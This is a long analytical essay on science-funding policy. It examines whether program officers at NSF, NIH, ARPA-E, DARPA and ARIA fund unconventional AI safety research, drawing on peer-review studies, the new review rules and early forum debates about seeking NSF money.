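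The order also put political pressure on the name of the whole field. Trump called people who still write "artificial intelligence" "the enemy", and MIT Technology Review raised the concern that the term had become a test of loyalty. An officer can easily pass that test by swapping the words without changing the research. A researcher who uses the old term in an application might wonder whether it will count against her, but no published evidence shows that it has.

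### Where is the subject still awkward?

By December 2026, American politicians spoke readily about extreme AI risks. Senator Bernie Sanders declared AI a national emergency and called on Congress to ban superintelligence. Trump praised the new term but added that the technology might sometimes be "too super" and that "we have to be a little bit careful with that." Giella also quoted Meta's chief AI officer, Alexandr Wang, who found it hard to imagine humanity keeping control of a superintelligence a thousand times smarter than people. A program officer who funds research on that problem is much less likely to look eccentric in 2026 than in early 2023.

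British officials faced fewer obstacles to using this language. In October 2023, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak said in a speech that humanity could lose control of AI completely, though he called this unlikely and extreme. A week later, the European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed the Bletchley Declaration, which warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most advanced models. A British official who wrote about loss of control in 2025 could therefore cite a prime minister's speech, even after a change of government.

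However, a senator like Sanders has more freedom than a career official and can demand a ban without consequences at work. A program officer who wanted to write that AI might cause human extinction would need approval from people trying to speed up its adoption. She could more easily write about control, reliability or rogue agents, all terms that DARPA has already used. The conclusion that development should slow down or stop is probably more awkward for her than the technical problem, because she can fund better ways to monitor AI agents without taking a position on the pace of development.

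Some of the resistance has come from scientists. In March 2024, VentureBeat reported, citing anonymous sources, that some NIST employees had threatened to resign over Paul Christiano's expected appointment to the AI Safety Institute. Christiano, a leading alignment researcher, had publicly said there was a substantial chance of an AI catastrophe, and the employees feared that the movement associated with such views would compromise the agency's objectivity. The Commerce Department appointed him the next month.

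An officer at a standards agency works with colleagues who care about measurement, and "existential risk" can sound to them like a claim that nobody can test. This pressure comes from the profession and would continue under any president. It also has a sound basis, since reviewers should ask how a project would show that it had made anything safer. NSF met that standard when it insisted on a precise safety property, though the requirement favored people who study robots.

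Researchers' habits also affect the language. Many who study deception or oversight because they worry about catastrophic risk describe their papers in terms of model behavior, because they can measure it. The UK institute's grant announcement gives a similar impression, since the economists who study what an AI system should remember and forget could describe their project accurately without mentioning existential risk.

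### Does wording affect awards?

The searches of early 2025 showed that wording can affect whether an agency examines a grant, but it is much less clear whether wording affects who wins one. *What Words Are Worth* (Markowitz, 2019) compared the abstracts of 19,569 NSF awards with the money each received. Larger awards tended to have longer abstracts, with fewer common words and more expressions of certainty. But the study covered only successful proposals, so it can't show that wording helped anyone win, and the abstracts may have been longer because large projects take longer to describe.

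No published study seems to have tested whether naming existential risk hurts an AI safety proposal. The UK institute wrote about loss of control and funded some projects that clearly address catastrophic risk, while NSF wrote about extreme events and, in its first round, funded none that clearly do. This is what one would expect if wording mattered, but the programs differed in too many other ways to isolate its effect. Even if wording did matter, it may have changed who applied or given reviewers different standards.

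An experiment could isolate the effect of wording on reviewers. An agency could prepare two versions of the same proposal, one about "loss of human control" and the other about "unexpected behavior after deployment", and randomly assign half the reviewers to each. If the true difference were large, say 20% of reviewers recommending the first version and 30% the second, the agency would need about 290 reviews of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting it. That is far more than a small safety program collects on any one proposal, but several agencies could run the test together using a set of proposals.

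The experiment would not show what officers do before and after review. Outsiders would need to compare proposals with similar scores to see whether officers passed over the ones that named catastrophic risk, or asked the winners to retitle their projects. NSF's public database has the final abstracts of funded projects but not the original applications, so outsiders cannot use it to tell whether an officer softened a title or the applicant wrote it that way.

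Drafts of the solicitations would be the most direct evidence. If an early draft of NSF's first AI safety call, in 2023, mentioned loss of human control and a superior crossed it out, a comment in the margin might explain why. Journalists can request such drafts under the Freedom of Information Act, but the law lets agencies withhold internal deliberations for 25 years, so NSF could keep these private until about 2048.

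## Do program officers take more risks when they are free to?

If outside scrutiny makes program officers cautious, they should take more risks when they can decide alone. From 1990 to 2006, any NSF program officer could award a Small Grant for Exploratory Research without outside review.

### NSF's exploratory grants

The grants grew out of a pilot that NSF's engineering directorate started in 1987. According to a brief assessment, reviewers would not have favored the pilot's projects, often because nobody had yet developed or tested the ideas behind them. NSF's director, Erich Bloch, extended the scheme to the whole agency, hoping to attract researchers who would not otherwise bring high-risk work to NSF.

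Researchers usually talked to an officer before applying, and the application was only a few pages long. In the early years a grant could not exceed $50,000, according to Seiken's *NSF Program Attempts To Address Concerns Of Peer Review Critics*. The money came from the officer's own program, which could spend at most 5% of its annual budget this way. NSF later raised the limit to $200,000 and then $400,000, though most grants stayed well below it.

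NSF hired SRI International, a nonprofit research company, to evaluate the grants. The evaluators interviewed 20 program officers, surveyed more than 4,000 grantees (80% replied) and traced citations and patents. *Evaluating transformative research programmes* (Wagner and Alexander, 2013) reported 4,972 awards worth $284 million, or about $57,000 each. A 2001 NSF review had found that the grants used only about 0.6% of the agency's budget. At that rate, a program with $10 million a year would make about one grant, although the rules allowed nearly nine.

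Some of the grants were very successful. In the early 1990s, a researcher proposed to study DNA by passing it through a tiny pore in a membrane, an idea that no refereed paper had yet suggested. The officer saw that success could cut the cost of reading DNA by several orders of magnitude. The team showed that such pores could detect strands of genetic material and measure their length, and companies now sell DNA sequencers that use the idea. Another grantee suspected that genes active in a honeybee's brain affected its behavior in the colony. Few people then considered the bee a suitable animal for genetics, but the work helped to found a new field.

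Wagner and Alexander linked more than 10% of the projects to transformative results and concluded that the officers had been too cautious. A National Academies report had suggested that about 3% of research projects would be transformative, so a rate above 10% suggested to them that officers had backed ideas that were likely to work. The low spending also suggested caution. They suggested that NSF may not have rewarded its staff for taking risks.

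### Was it caution?

The success rate is poor evidence of caution, because an officer who judges ideas well would also succeed often, and the evaluation can't distinguish good judgment from a preference for safe projects. The figure itself is also uncertain. The evaluators found their leading cases through grantees' survey answers and officers' comments, then checked them against citations and other records. They had no control group, so nobody knows how many ordinary NSF grants would have earned the same label. Before they began, they expected about 10% of the projects to have significant outcomes and 1% to have spectacular ones. Whether "more than 10%" is surprising depends on which kind of outcome they were counting.

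Even an officer who chooses perfectly can have a high success rate while spending too little. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she has five ideas with a 12% chance of a transformative result and twenty with a 2% chance. Her success rate would be 12% if she funded only the best five and 4% if she funded all 25. But at $57,000 a grant, even the weaker ideas would cost only about $2.9 million per transformative result, which would be a bargain if the results were comparable in value to DNA sequencing. So Wagner and Alexander may be right that officers should have made more of these grants, but the success rate of the grants they did make doesn't show that.

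The low spending is better evidence, though it has several possible explanations. The 5% was a ceiling, and NSF did not require officers to reach it. Each exploratory grant left less money for proposals that reviewers had already praised. Small grants also take up an officer's time. To spend $500,000 on them, she had to hold at least nine sets of conversations and make nine decisions on her own judgment, when she could have spent the same money on one or two proposals from a panel's list. Each small grant was quicker to decide, though, because she had no reviewers to recruit and no panel to run.

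Researchers may not have asked for the grants. Seiken described them as still not widely known several years after they began. In 2005, NSF funded 76% of the exploratory proposals it received, more than three times the rate for reviewed ones, so officers were not rejecting many bold applications. But an officer who disliked an idea could say so on the telephone, and the researcher would then not apply. NSF's records can't show how many ideas were dropped this way.

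Only about a quarter of the grantees said that fear of the review panel was extremely important in their decision to apply, because their idea was too risky, too new, too controversial or contrary to accepted views. Many of the others may just have wanted a quick answer. At least 220 grants had "Katrina" in the title and paid for research after the 2005 hurricane, when evidence would have been lost before a panel could review the proposals.

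Two engineering divisions and the one that handled artificial intelligence used the grants most. Every division had the same rules, which suggests that the rules alone did not hold officers back. The difference could come from the officers, their bosses or the kind of research. For example, a computer scientist can try an idea on $57,000 more easily than an oceanographer can.

The lack of any reward for the extra effort seems a more likely reason for the low spending than fear of blame for a failed award. Either would explain it, but these grants were so small that a failure should have done an officer little harm.

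The grants' successor, EAGER (Early-concept Grants for Exploratory Research), works in much the same way. In December 2025, NSF raised the limit from $300,000 to $400,000 over two years. At the costs assumed earlier, that would pay for one student for both years and an engineer for about ten months. The computer scientist who wants to study hidden abilities could do a lot with that if she used models somebody else had trained. NSF has no budget target for transformative research, according to its *FAQ* on the subject. If an officer discourages her from applying for an EAGER grant, she can apply anyway, but the same officer may review the proposal.

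### Overruling reviewers at ARPA-E

The Advanced Research Projects Agency–Energy, or ARPA-E, gives much better evidence, because its officials collect outside reviews but are free to ignore them. It is part of the US Department of Energy and made its first awards in 2009. Its program directors are technical experts on three-year terms. Each designs a program around a technical target and asks for short concept papers. The director then invites some applicants to submit full proposals and sends these to reviewers. Applicants can reply to the reviews. The director then recommends which proposals to fund, and the head of the agency nearly always agrees.

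*Uncertainty and Individual Discretion in Allocating Research Funds* (Goldstein and Kearney, 2024) uses the agency's internal records on 1,216 full proposals from 2009 to 2015. Proposals received about three reviews each on average, with scores from 1 to 5, and 31% won funding. With these records, the paper can compare the projects program directors chose with those that would have won if the agency had ranked proposals only by score.

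A project counted as "promoted" if it won funding despite an average score that would have put it below the cutoff. In a program that funded nine proposals, for example, every winner outside the top nine was promoted. Of 165 completed projects, worth $393 million in total, 55% were promoted. The share changes little if proposals are ranked by their lowest score (52%) or their highest (47%) instead.

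The directors gave the reviewers' scores some weight. If scores had made no difference, about 69% of the projects would have counted as promoted. Within a given program, an extra point in a proposal's average score raised its chance of selection by 19 percentage points, compared with about 47 under strict ranking.

Goldstein and Kearney also found that directors liked proposals that divided the reviewers. A panel that ranks by average score would treat a proposal with scores of 5, 4 and 3 the same as one with scores of 4, 4 and 4, but the researchers estimated that the divisive proposal had about a 14-point better chance at ARPA-E. The one enthusiastic reviewer seems to have helped. Once the researchers accounted for the highest score, a low score from another reviewer made no clear difference. Directors also appeared to favor proposals that reviewers called "creative", a word used in only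 2% of reviews.

The finding about disagreement is the weaker of the two. It loses statistical significance without the proposals that had fewer than three reviews, while the finding about enthusiastic reviewers gets stronger. Disagreement is also an imperfect measure of risk, because reviewers can disagree when one of them is outside his field or in a bad mood. Several program directors told Goldstein and Kearney that they paid more attention to comments than to scores, and some gave less weight to reviewers they knew to be harsh.

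Overruling the reviewers did not seem to do any harm. Promoted projects did about as well as the others in publications, patents and signs of commercial interest, such as private investment or a new company. But with only 165 projects, a simple comparison would usually miss a gap of less than about 20 percentage points in the share with at least one publication, which was 45% overall. The data also stop in early 2016, only a few years after most of the projects began, so a breakthrough battery might not have reached a customer by then.

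Most importantly, nobody knows how the rejected proposals with high scores would have performed. Goldstein and Kearney compared promoted projects with other funded projects, all of which a director had approved. Their results are good evidence that directors can overrule reviewers without filling the portfolio with duds, but not that the directors chose better than the reviewers would have. (Kearney also works for a venture capital firm that backs some companies with ARPA-E funding, which the paper discloses.)

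NSF's officers may also overrule a panel, but in the instrument program that Bott observed in the 1980s, they made only two or three changes to the panel's ranking. One small program can't represent all of NSF, but this is far less than half the portfolio. The difference suggests that permission to overrule reviewers matters less than whether officers' colleagues and superiors expect them to do so. The staff whom Goldstein and Kearney interviewed described a culture of pushing directors to take risks.

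Scientists' own preferences probably don't explain the difference. In *Choose Your Moments*, Carson, Graff Zivin and Shrader asked a large sample of biomedical researchers to choose between hypothetical projects with different review scores. The researchers consistently preferred projects on which reviewers disagreed. Most NSF officers are scientists too, and if they share this preference, something in the job may keep them from acting on it. Still, a project that divides reviewers is easier to choose when the choice is hypothetical and nobody will have to answer for it later.

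### Discretion at the National Institutes of Health

The evidence from NIH is less favorable to officials. Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in *Administrative discretion in scientific funding*, studied a long-running fellowship for young biomedical researchers. Outside reviewers score the applicants, but the staff and leaders of each NIH institute can pass over an applicant with a good score for one with a worse score. Ginther and Heggeness found that the reviewers' scores predicted who would have a successful research career better than the officials' choices did.

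Officials at NIH and ARPA-E were trying to do different things, so the results don't show that those at ARPA-E have better judgment. *Advancing biomedical science through investments in elite training*, which draws on interviews with NIH staff, describes fellowship decisions that depend partly on each institute's research priorities. An official who picks a slightly weaker applicant to get someone working on a neglected disease may have done exactly what the institute wanted, but the applicant's later career would count against the official in a study of this kind.

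The measure of success also matters. A young researcher usually shows independence by winning a large grant, and reviewers decide who gets those, so it is not surprising that one group of reviewers can predict whom the next group will like. At ARPA-E, some measures, such as private investment, depended on people outside the grant system.

For AI safety, the NIH result is a useful warning about overruling panels when choosing which people to fund, while the ARPA-E result is more relevant to choosing projects. An officer who overrules a panel to fund a promising student in an established discipline probably knows less than the panel does. Overruling a panel on how to detect deception in AI systems may be easier to justify because the experts have no long record of being right about that, although the officer doesn't have one either.

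### The ARPA model

ARPA-E copied DARPA, and other governments and agencies have copied both. *Funding Breakthrough Research* (Azoulay, Fuchs and colleagues, 2018) identifies four features the two agencies share: a flexible organization, programs that managers design themselves, freedom to select projects, and active management of those projects. Several of these features change what a program manager stands to gain or lose.

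Fixed terms are the best-known way to free program officers to take risks. Goldstein and Kearney argued that a manager who can't stay has no reason to build up a record of safe choices. But a DARPA manager has to find another job when her term ends. Azoulay and colleagues called the post a launching pad for prominent careers and listed former managers who went on to run a university, a federal agency and DARPA itself. A manager who hopes for a similar career would want at least one visible success, which might make her bolder than a career official or lead her to favor projects that will produce results before she leaves.

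NSF's rotators also serve short terms, and they were there throughout the years when NSF hardly used its exploratory grants, so a time limit alone is evidently not enough to make officers take more risks. NSF could learn more by checking its records to see whether rotators made more of these grants than permanent officers did. It should do so soon, because it plans to cut most of the rotators.

The authority to stop a project is probably more valuable. Suppose a project costs $1 million a year for three years and has a 20% chance of a result worth $10 million to the public. If the officer has to pay for all three years, she should expect to lose $1 million (0.2 × 10 − 3). If a test at the end of the first year shows whether the project will work, she pays for the other two years only when it will. Her expected cost falls to $1.4 million, which is less than the expected benefit of $2 million,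 so the project becomes worth funding.

| What the officer can do | Expected gain, in millions |
|---|---|
| Pay for all three years | −$1.0 |
| Stop after a perfect test | +$0.6 |
| Stop after a test that also fails half of the good projects | −$0.2 |
| Stop after a test that also passes half of the bad projects | −$0.2 |

The last two rows matter for AI safety. ARPA-E can write good tests because it usually knows what it wants. In its 2010 program on car batteries, it asked for systems that cost $250 or less per kilowatt-hour of storage, when the usual price was $800 to $1,200. There is no such number for a method meant to keep a future AI system honest. An officer who has to invent a milestone may keep projects because they meet it and stop others that would have mattered.

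ARPA-E's managers have this authority and can end a failing project quickly, according to Physics Today's *ARPA–E can't reach the promised land alone*. *Know when to fold 'em* (2020), an earlier paper by Goldstein and Kearney, describes it as a set of options to abandon, shrink or expand a project's budget or schedule. In their later data, the average completed project ran for 2.7 years instead of the planned 2.2 and cost $2.38 million instead of $2.14 million, so the managers' changes added time and money overall. Some of this was surely sensible support for projects that were going well, but some may have been reluctance to give up.

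Recruiting from outside brings in people with their own ideas. DARPA can hire without the usual civil service rules and pay more than other agencies, and its managers look out for young researchers who might succeed them. Recruiting this way would be harder in AI safety, where leading companies can outbid any agency and the specialists tend to know one another. ARPA-E gives a proposal to a different program director if the usual one has a conflict of interest, but in a very small field there might be nobody else suitable.

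Judging by portfolio is the hardest feature for agencies to put into practice. Azoulay and colleagues pointed out that one success can justify many failures, but that successes are too rare to measure before the next budget vote. DARPA can point to the internet, but ARPA-E, founded half a century later, had no comparable success when they wrote. A new AI safety program would be in ARPA-E's position, and it might never have a success that outsiders could recognize.

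None of these features guarantees boldness. DARPA has had temporary managers for most of its history, but its willingness to fund distant, uncertain research has varied with its directors and with politics. In the 1960s, managers had great autonomy and could carry unspent money into later years. During the Vietnam War, the agency turned toward military applications, and Congress required defense research to have a direct link to a military function. Tony Tether, who became director in 2001, made more use of milestones that teams had to meet for their projects to continue. Under him, the share of money going to university researchers fell by half while the total stayed about the same.

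### Where the model fits

Azoulay and colleagues thought the model suits research that has a practical mission, concerns a technology still early in its development, and belongs to a field where the existing system neglects good ideas. By these criteria, it would not suit pure mathematics, which has no practical mission, or work on better petrol engines, which are already a mature technology.

AI safety meets this standard fairly well. It has a mission, its methods are at an early stage, and companies have limited commercial reasons to study dangers that their customers haven't met. But the model also depends on a manager who can say what success would look like. A good manager could probably do that for research on reliable robots or on evaluations that an AI system can't cheat. For the question of whether a much more capable system would turn against its operators, she would have to pick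 one theory of the danger and build a program around it.

Parliament set up Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) in 2022, following DARPA's example, and the law says it may give particular weight to research with a high risk of failure. One of its first program directors, David Dalrymple, designed a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. The plan was to have AI systems help build mathematical models of the world, and then to allow an AI system to act only if somebody could prove, within such a model, that its actions were safe enough. Plenty of alignment researchers doubted that anyone could model the world well enough for this to work, so a panel that had to agree would have struggled to approve the program at that size.

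An official at ARIA used his freedom to spend public money on an unconventional approach to catastrophic risk. It is less clear that the freedom made him bold, since he was arguing for this approach before ARIA hired him, and ARIA hired him partly for his ideas. If an agency picks bold people and then gives them freedom, its record can't show how freedom would affect NSF's current officers.

NSF's own attempt at the model gives more of the freedom to the researchers. The agency announced X-Labs in May 2026 and will spend $1.5 billion over the next decade on independent teams of scientists, engineers and entrepreneurs that pursue a set objective. It will pay the teams as they reach milestones. Stone described them as "time-bound organizations" and promised that when NSF directs research, it will specify the objective and never the method.

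X-Labs could suit some safety research very well, since a lab could employ engineers that an ordinary grant can't pay for. But officials still choose the objectives. In September, NSF invited proposals on AI for physical systems and previewed two other topics, one called "From Sequence to Function" and one on the physical limits of computation. The lack of a safety topic isn't a failing, since X-Labs is not a safety program, but someone with a new idea about controlling AI agents has to wait until an official decides that the subject deserves a lab.

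### NSF's new review rules

In December 2025, NSF gave its ordinary program officers more freedom as well. It did so because a 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog of unreviewed proposals, the agency had lost many of its staff, and it wanted to commit as much of its budget as possible by September 30. According to the memo to staff, officers generally know enough to make a recommendation without the usual three or more reviews.

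| | Before | Since December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews of a full proposal | At least three, unless the officer justified fewer | At least two, one of which may be internal if outside reviewers fall through |
| Proposals with high scores | A panel discussed them | The officer can recommend an award without a discussion |
| Proposals with low scores | The officer could decline them without discussion, but a panelist could ask for one | The officer should decline them without discussion, and panelists can't object |
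| Panel summaries | Often longer | Usually three to five sentences |
| Way of paying | Full payment at the start already preferred | Same preference, with limited exceptions |

It is doubtful that more freedom will lead NSF to fund more proposals that divide experts, although Goldstein and Kearney's findings might suggest it. An officer can now move quickly on a proposal that the reviewers all like or all dislike, but proposals that divide them still need a discussion. NSF's biology directorate uses panels to deliberate on proposals with variable scores, according to FASEB, a federation of biological research societies. An officer who is short of time and facing a September deadline can therefore avoid a meeting by funding proposals that all the reviewers like.

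The new rules also give less power to enthusiastic reviewers, who were very important at ARPA-E. Until December, a panelist who loved a proposal with poor scores could insist that the panel discuss it, but now the officer's decision to set it aside is final. The "Golden Tickets" that NSF announced nine months later would return some of this power to reviewers as an experiment.

Cutting the number of reviewers from three to two can hurt or help an unconventional proposal, depending on how program officers use the reviews. Suppose that 20% of qualified reviewers would love the proposal and 30% would hate it. The cut lowers the chance that at least one reviewer loves it from 49% to 36%, but raises the chance that none hates it from 34% to 49%. This hurts the proposal if officers look for one enthusiastic reviewer, as at ARPA-E, and helps it if they mainly want to avoid a damning review. From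 what is known about NSF's officers, they seem closer to the second case, so fewer reviews may help unconventional research there.

The payment rule works against the rest, because paying in full at the start removes the option to stop a project early, and that option can make a risky project worth trying. The president's order on grants has also given the program officer more people to satisfy.

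NIH has made similar changes for similar reasons. Its panels will discuss only 30% to 35% of applications for the January 2027 round, instead of about half, according to NIH's *Continuation of Modifications to Peer Review Practices* (2026). The middle third will be labeled "competitive but not discussed" and can still win funding. NIH officials will have to choose among many applications that no panel has discussed, and Ginther and Heggeness's results give some reason to worry about how well they will choose.

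At NSF, the loss of staff may matter more than any of the rules. In February 2026 the agency had 65% of the staff it had a year earlier, mostly because people accepted an offer to resign (Cobb, 2026, *NSB Receives Update on NSF Restructuring and Changes to Merit Review*). If program officers left at the same rate as other staff, and proposals kept arriving at the same rate, each remaining officer would have about 54% more proposals to handle. NSF planned to start hiring again.

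Wagner and Alexander found that the most fruitful exploratory grants came out of a series of conversations between a researcher and an officer who knew the field. Often the researcher had not realized how important the idea might be. The new rules don't forbid such conversations, and the larger EAGER grants make them more worthwhile. But an officer with 50% more proposals to handle doesn't have time for them, and no one at NSF will notice if she skips them.

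## Is goal displacement the right explanation?

A program can have a conventional portfolio even if nobody in the agency has a reason to be cautious. Researchers may propose what they already do, and reviewers may prefer ideas they recognize. The solicitation may have asked for conventional work. Officials may also sincerely believe that the failures of today's systems matter more than loss of control over future ones, or that researchers can do more about them.

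A list of awards can't show which explanation is right, because all of them predict mostly conventional winners. Their predictions differ for the stages before an award. In the table, an unconventional proposal is one far from what an established field already does, such as the study of whether an AI system can hide its abilities.

| Explanation | Applications | Review scores | Officers' departures from the ranking | Awards |
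|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers propose what they already do | Few unconventional ones, even under a broad call | No penalty for unconventional proposals | Few, in no particular direction | About as conventional as the applications |
| Reviewers prefer the familiar | Some unconventional ones | Lower for unconventional proposals | Few, or in favor of unconventional proposals | More conventional than the applications |
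| The solicitation asked for conventional work | Few unconventional ones, but more when the call changes | Low for proposals that don't fit the call | Few | A close match to the call |
| Officials sincerely prefer near-term problems | Some unconventional ones, if the call allows them | No penalty | Toward conventional proposals, even when nobody is watching | More conventional than the highly rated proposals |
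| Officials respond to incentives | Some unconventional ones, if the call allows them | No penalty | Toward conventional proposals, mainly when superiors would notice | More conventional than the highly rated proposals |

Several explanations can be true at once. An officer also drafts the call and chooses the reviewers, so she may be partly responsible for a conventional set of applications or a cautious panel.

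### What it costs to move a researcher

The best evidence that researchers stick to their subjects comes from NIH, which lets them propose almost anything related to health but also sets money aside for calls for proposals on particular topics. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) uses these calls to estimate how much funding it takes to change what a scientist works on.

Myers used software to compare the text of each call with each scientist's earlier papers. It treated two documents as similar if both made heavy use of the same rare topics. About one in 1,800 of the 20.2 million pairings of a scientist with a call led to an application. Similarity mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being in the top 1% for similarity to a call had roughly 100 times the effect of being at the 80th percentile.

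NIH had to quadruple the funding a scientist could expect to win to shift the scientist's work by one standard deviation of similarity. An earlier version of the paper, whose abstract appears in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), put this at an extra $1 million a year and called the change "qualitatively small". Myers gives the example of a virologist who has tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. One standard deviation is roughly the difference between testing a dengue vaccine on monkeys next and testing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV.

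An $800,000 grant with a 20% chance of success has an expected value of $160,000. To quadruple that, an agency could offer $3.2 million at the same odds or raise the chance of success to 80%. NSF's AI safety program capped its largest awards at $1.5 million, so it probably couldn't have drawn many control theorists into research on deceptive language models, even if its program officers had wanted to.

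The NIH estimate may be too high for computer science. A single piece of equipment in a biomedical laboratory often costs more than $100,000, while a computer scientist can start on a new problem with rented chips. NIH staff also told Myers that they chose topics for the calls to fill "portfolio gaps", areas where the agency had no active grants. If scientists were avoiding those areas for other reasons, part of the extra money compensated them for an unattractive topic rather than for the distance.

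Job security also affects what researchers propose. Myers and Tham (2023), in *Money, Time, and Grant Design*, offered hypothetical grants with randomly varied terms to a nationally representative sample of academics. Longer grants made tenured professors, but not other academics, more willing to take risks. An untenured researcher may therefore propose safe work even when the program officer would welcome a riskier project.

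Many people in AI safety with unconventional ideas worked outside universities. A forum post, *AI safety orgs should apply for government grants*, said that professors, university employees and staff of established laboratories had the clearest route to public money, and that others might have to become affiliates of an existing organization. If few people outside universities applied to NSF, its program officers had little unconventional work to turn down.

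### How reviewers treat new ideas

Boudreau, Guinan and colleagues (2016), in *Looking Across and Looking Beyond the Knowledge Frontier*, ran an experiment inside a real grant competition at an American medical school. They recruited 142 of the school's researchers and randomly assigned each of them 15 of 150 short proposals on hormone-related disease. The reviewers scored each proposal's likely impact from 1 to 10, without knowing who had written it or who else was reviewing it.

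To measure novelty, a librarian tagged each proposal with standard medical keywords, and Boudreau and colleagues calculated what share of the keyword pairs had never appeared together in the published literature. The most novel proposals scored an estimated 2.67 points lower than the least novel, about one standard deviation of the scores, after adjustments for the topic, the author's record and features such as length. The most novel fifth of proposals accounted for most of this difference. Among the less novel ones, a little more novelty raised the score.

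Reviewers were also harder on work close to their own. The closest reviewers in the experiment gave scores about one point lower than the most distant, which complicates the idea that reviewers prefer the familiar. A panel of control theorists might be especially good at finding faults in a control theory proposal and easier on one about language models, unless the language model proposal looked too strange. The choice of reviewers could matter a great deal. When Boudreau and colleagues re-ranked the proposals using only the closest experts' scores, the average proposal moved by about 32 places out of 150.

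Self-interest did not seem to explain the scores. Reviewers were no harsher on proposals that were both novel and close to their own work, which would threaten them most, and senior and junior reviewers behaved alike. Boudreau and colleagues thought it more likely that experts misjudge ideas outside the framework they know. If so, novel proposals could still get low scores even if an agency removed every career incentive for its officers to be cautious.

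The evidence on novelty is weaker than the evidence on closeness, because researchers can't randomly assign novelty to proposals. The estimate rests on the 689 reviews of proposals from within the university, and Boudreau and colleagues could not rule out that highly novel ideas are worse on average. In the medical school's data, novel proposals got lower scores, but reviewers disagreed about them no more than about other proposals. This counts against the explanation from Carson and colleagues, who attribute agencies' conservatism partly to averaging scores, on the grounds that novel ideas are less likely to get consistently high ratings.

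Reviewers can also make each other more cautious. Lane, Teplitskiy and colleagues (2021), in *Conservatism Gets Funded?*, ran two experiments with 369 reviewers and 97 medical research proposals. Each reviewer scored a proposal, saw made-up scores attributed to other experts, and could then revise the original score. Compared with reviewers who saw scores similar to their own, those who saw lower scores cut theirs by 0.76 points, while those who saw higher scores raised theirs by only 0.45.

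Suppose one proposal gets a 7 and a 3, and another gets two 5s, so both average 5. If the first proposal's two reviewers see each other's scores and react as reviewers did in the experiments, the 7 falls to 6.24 and the 3 rises to 3.45. That proposal's average drops to about 4.85, while the other's stays at 5. A drop of 0.15 is small, but it could decide which of two closely matched proposals wins.

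The asymmetry is less certain than these figures suggest. Only proposals with middling first scores could receive either treatment at random, and for those the fall was 0.63 and the rise 0.56. The gap was larger, at 0.91 against 0.51, when Lane and colleagues compared the same reviewer's reactions to different proposals. They did not measure how novel the proposals were. They link the asymmetry to conservatism by inferring that a panel that dwells on weaknesses will favor projects with few weaknesses over projects with great strengths and obvious flaws.

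NSF's panels met and talked, so both effects could have influenced its AI safety awards. But these experiments come from medicine, and no published data show how NSF's reviewers scored unconventional safety proposals.

### The call and the people who wrote it

The solicitation explains a lot about NSF's program, because it required precise safety properties, which control theorists and formal methods experts were well prepared to supply. The UK call focused on loss of control and likewise led to at least some awards on that subject.

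An official who fills a conventional call with conventional projects has not displaced any goal, but goal displacement may have occurred when the call was written. It would have occurred then if a superior cut loss of control from a draft to avoid trouble, but not if the drafters simply wrote down what they thought would make AI safe.

Officials sometimes write calls to get around cautious reviewers. Thomas Insel, then director of the National Institute of Mental Health, said that his institute used targeted calls partly for "high-risk science that may suffer in peer review of unsolicited applications". The data in Myers fit this description. Applications to targeted calls had worse review scores than open applications (an average of 217 compared with 198, where lower is better) but won almost as often (47% compared with 50%). Different panels reviewed the two groups, so the scores aren't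 strictly comparable, but at least these officials did not use their control over the call to protect themselves by choosing safer science.

A sincere preference for near-term problems is the hardest explanation to distinguish from incentives. An official can care about self-driving cars without any career motive, because the cars have already killed people and researchers can measure whether a new method prevents crashes. Nobody has such a measure for a future system that resists its operators. An official who values a 5% improvement on an existing problem more than a guess about a hypothetical one may be wrong, but she is still pursuing the program's goal.

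Differences in belief could also explain why the British and American programs differ. Britain set up its institute to study the risks of advanced AI, so people who already worried about losing control of AI had a reason to work there. NSF recruits many of its officers from established academic fields. Each group could have produced its current portfolio by acting on its own convictions.

If officers' choices reflect conviction, they should make similar choices whether or not they are being monitored. NSF's exploratory grants come close to testing this. Officers make little use of them, but sincere skepticism about odd ideas would explain that just as well as a lack of reward would.

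Beliefs and incentives can also reinforce each other. If an officer's superiors praise her robot projects for ten years, she may come to believe sincerely that robots are the best way to study AI safety. Asking her would not reveal what she would have believed in another job.

### What people expected of NSF in 2022

A year before NSF published its AI safety call, people worried about advanced AI debated whether to ask the agency for money. Their predictions are useful because they could not have been fitted to the results.

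In January 2022, *Action* (Murphy, 2022) asked readers of the Effective Altruism Forum, a discussion site for people who try to do as much good as possible, to suggest AI safety to NSF. The agency was inviting suggestions for the 2023 topics of its Convergence Accelerator, a program for applied research across disciplines. Murphy quoted an email from Shiri Dori-Hacohen, a researcher whom the program had funded, who wrote that a coordinated response two years earlier had led NSF to choose disinformation as a topic, which brought $9 million in federal funding. She argued that even if NSF didn't choose AI safety, the responses might change the minds of the program managers who read them, who had "incredible influence on the field".

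A commenter called Larks replied that the field was short of good applicants rather than money, so private funders already had more than they could spend well. Larks added that NSF's reviewers might have prestigious qualifications without understanding the problem, and that its process took more than six months, so many of the best safety researchers would go elsewhere. Larks expected the grants to go largely to "existing academics in related fields" who could reframe their research as safety, which would dilute the field without contributing much to it.

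Another commenter, Habryka, thought NSF's involvement would probably do net harm. People at several organizations had told Habryka that they regretted taking government money because it distorted their research. Habryka also believed that agencies like NSF had derailed whole fields, such as nanotechnology. Another fear was that prestigious work on the dangers of advanced AI could speed up a race to build it. Habryka described these comments as rough notes and gave no names or data, so readers couldn't check the claims.

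Murphy accepted that some money would be wasted but thought the good research would make up for it, and doubted that private funding would stay so plentiful. To prevent vague grants, Murphy suggested asking NSF to fund only something concrete, such as mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what the parts of a neural network do. Murphy also pointed to a 2019 federal plan for AI research that discussed badly specified goals and long-term safety. The government had therefore written about these subjects well before 2023, though a broad federal plan is not the stated goal of any one program.

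On LessWrong, a related forum where Murphy posted the same appeal (*Action*), the discussion was more about status. One commenter expected the credential of an NSF grant to make safety research more believable to policymakers. A supporter thought the community exaggerated academia's bad incentives and undervalued having many more intelligent people working on the problem. A skeptic worried that universities would adopt the field's current way of thinking and be slow to accept a better one. Another participant leaned slightly against NSF's involvement, but expected the field to grow and become more diverse, with a lot of money going to pointless work and a smaller amount to very valuable work.

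When NSF announced its $20 million program in February 2023, one forum user compared the sum to a year of worldwide spending on AI safety. Another noticed that the call for proposals allowed research that would make AI more capable as well as safer.

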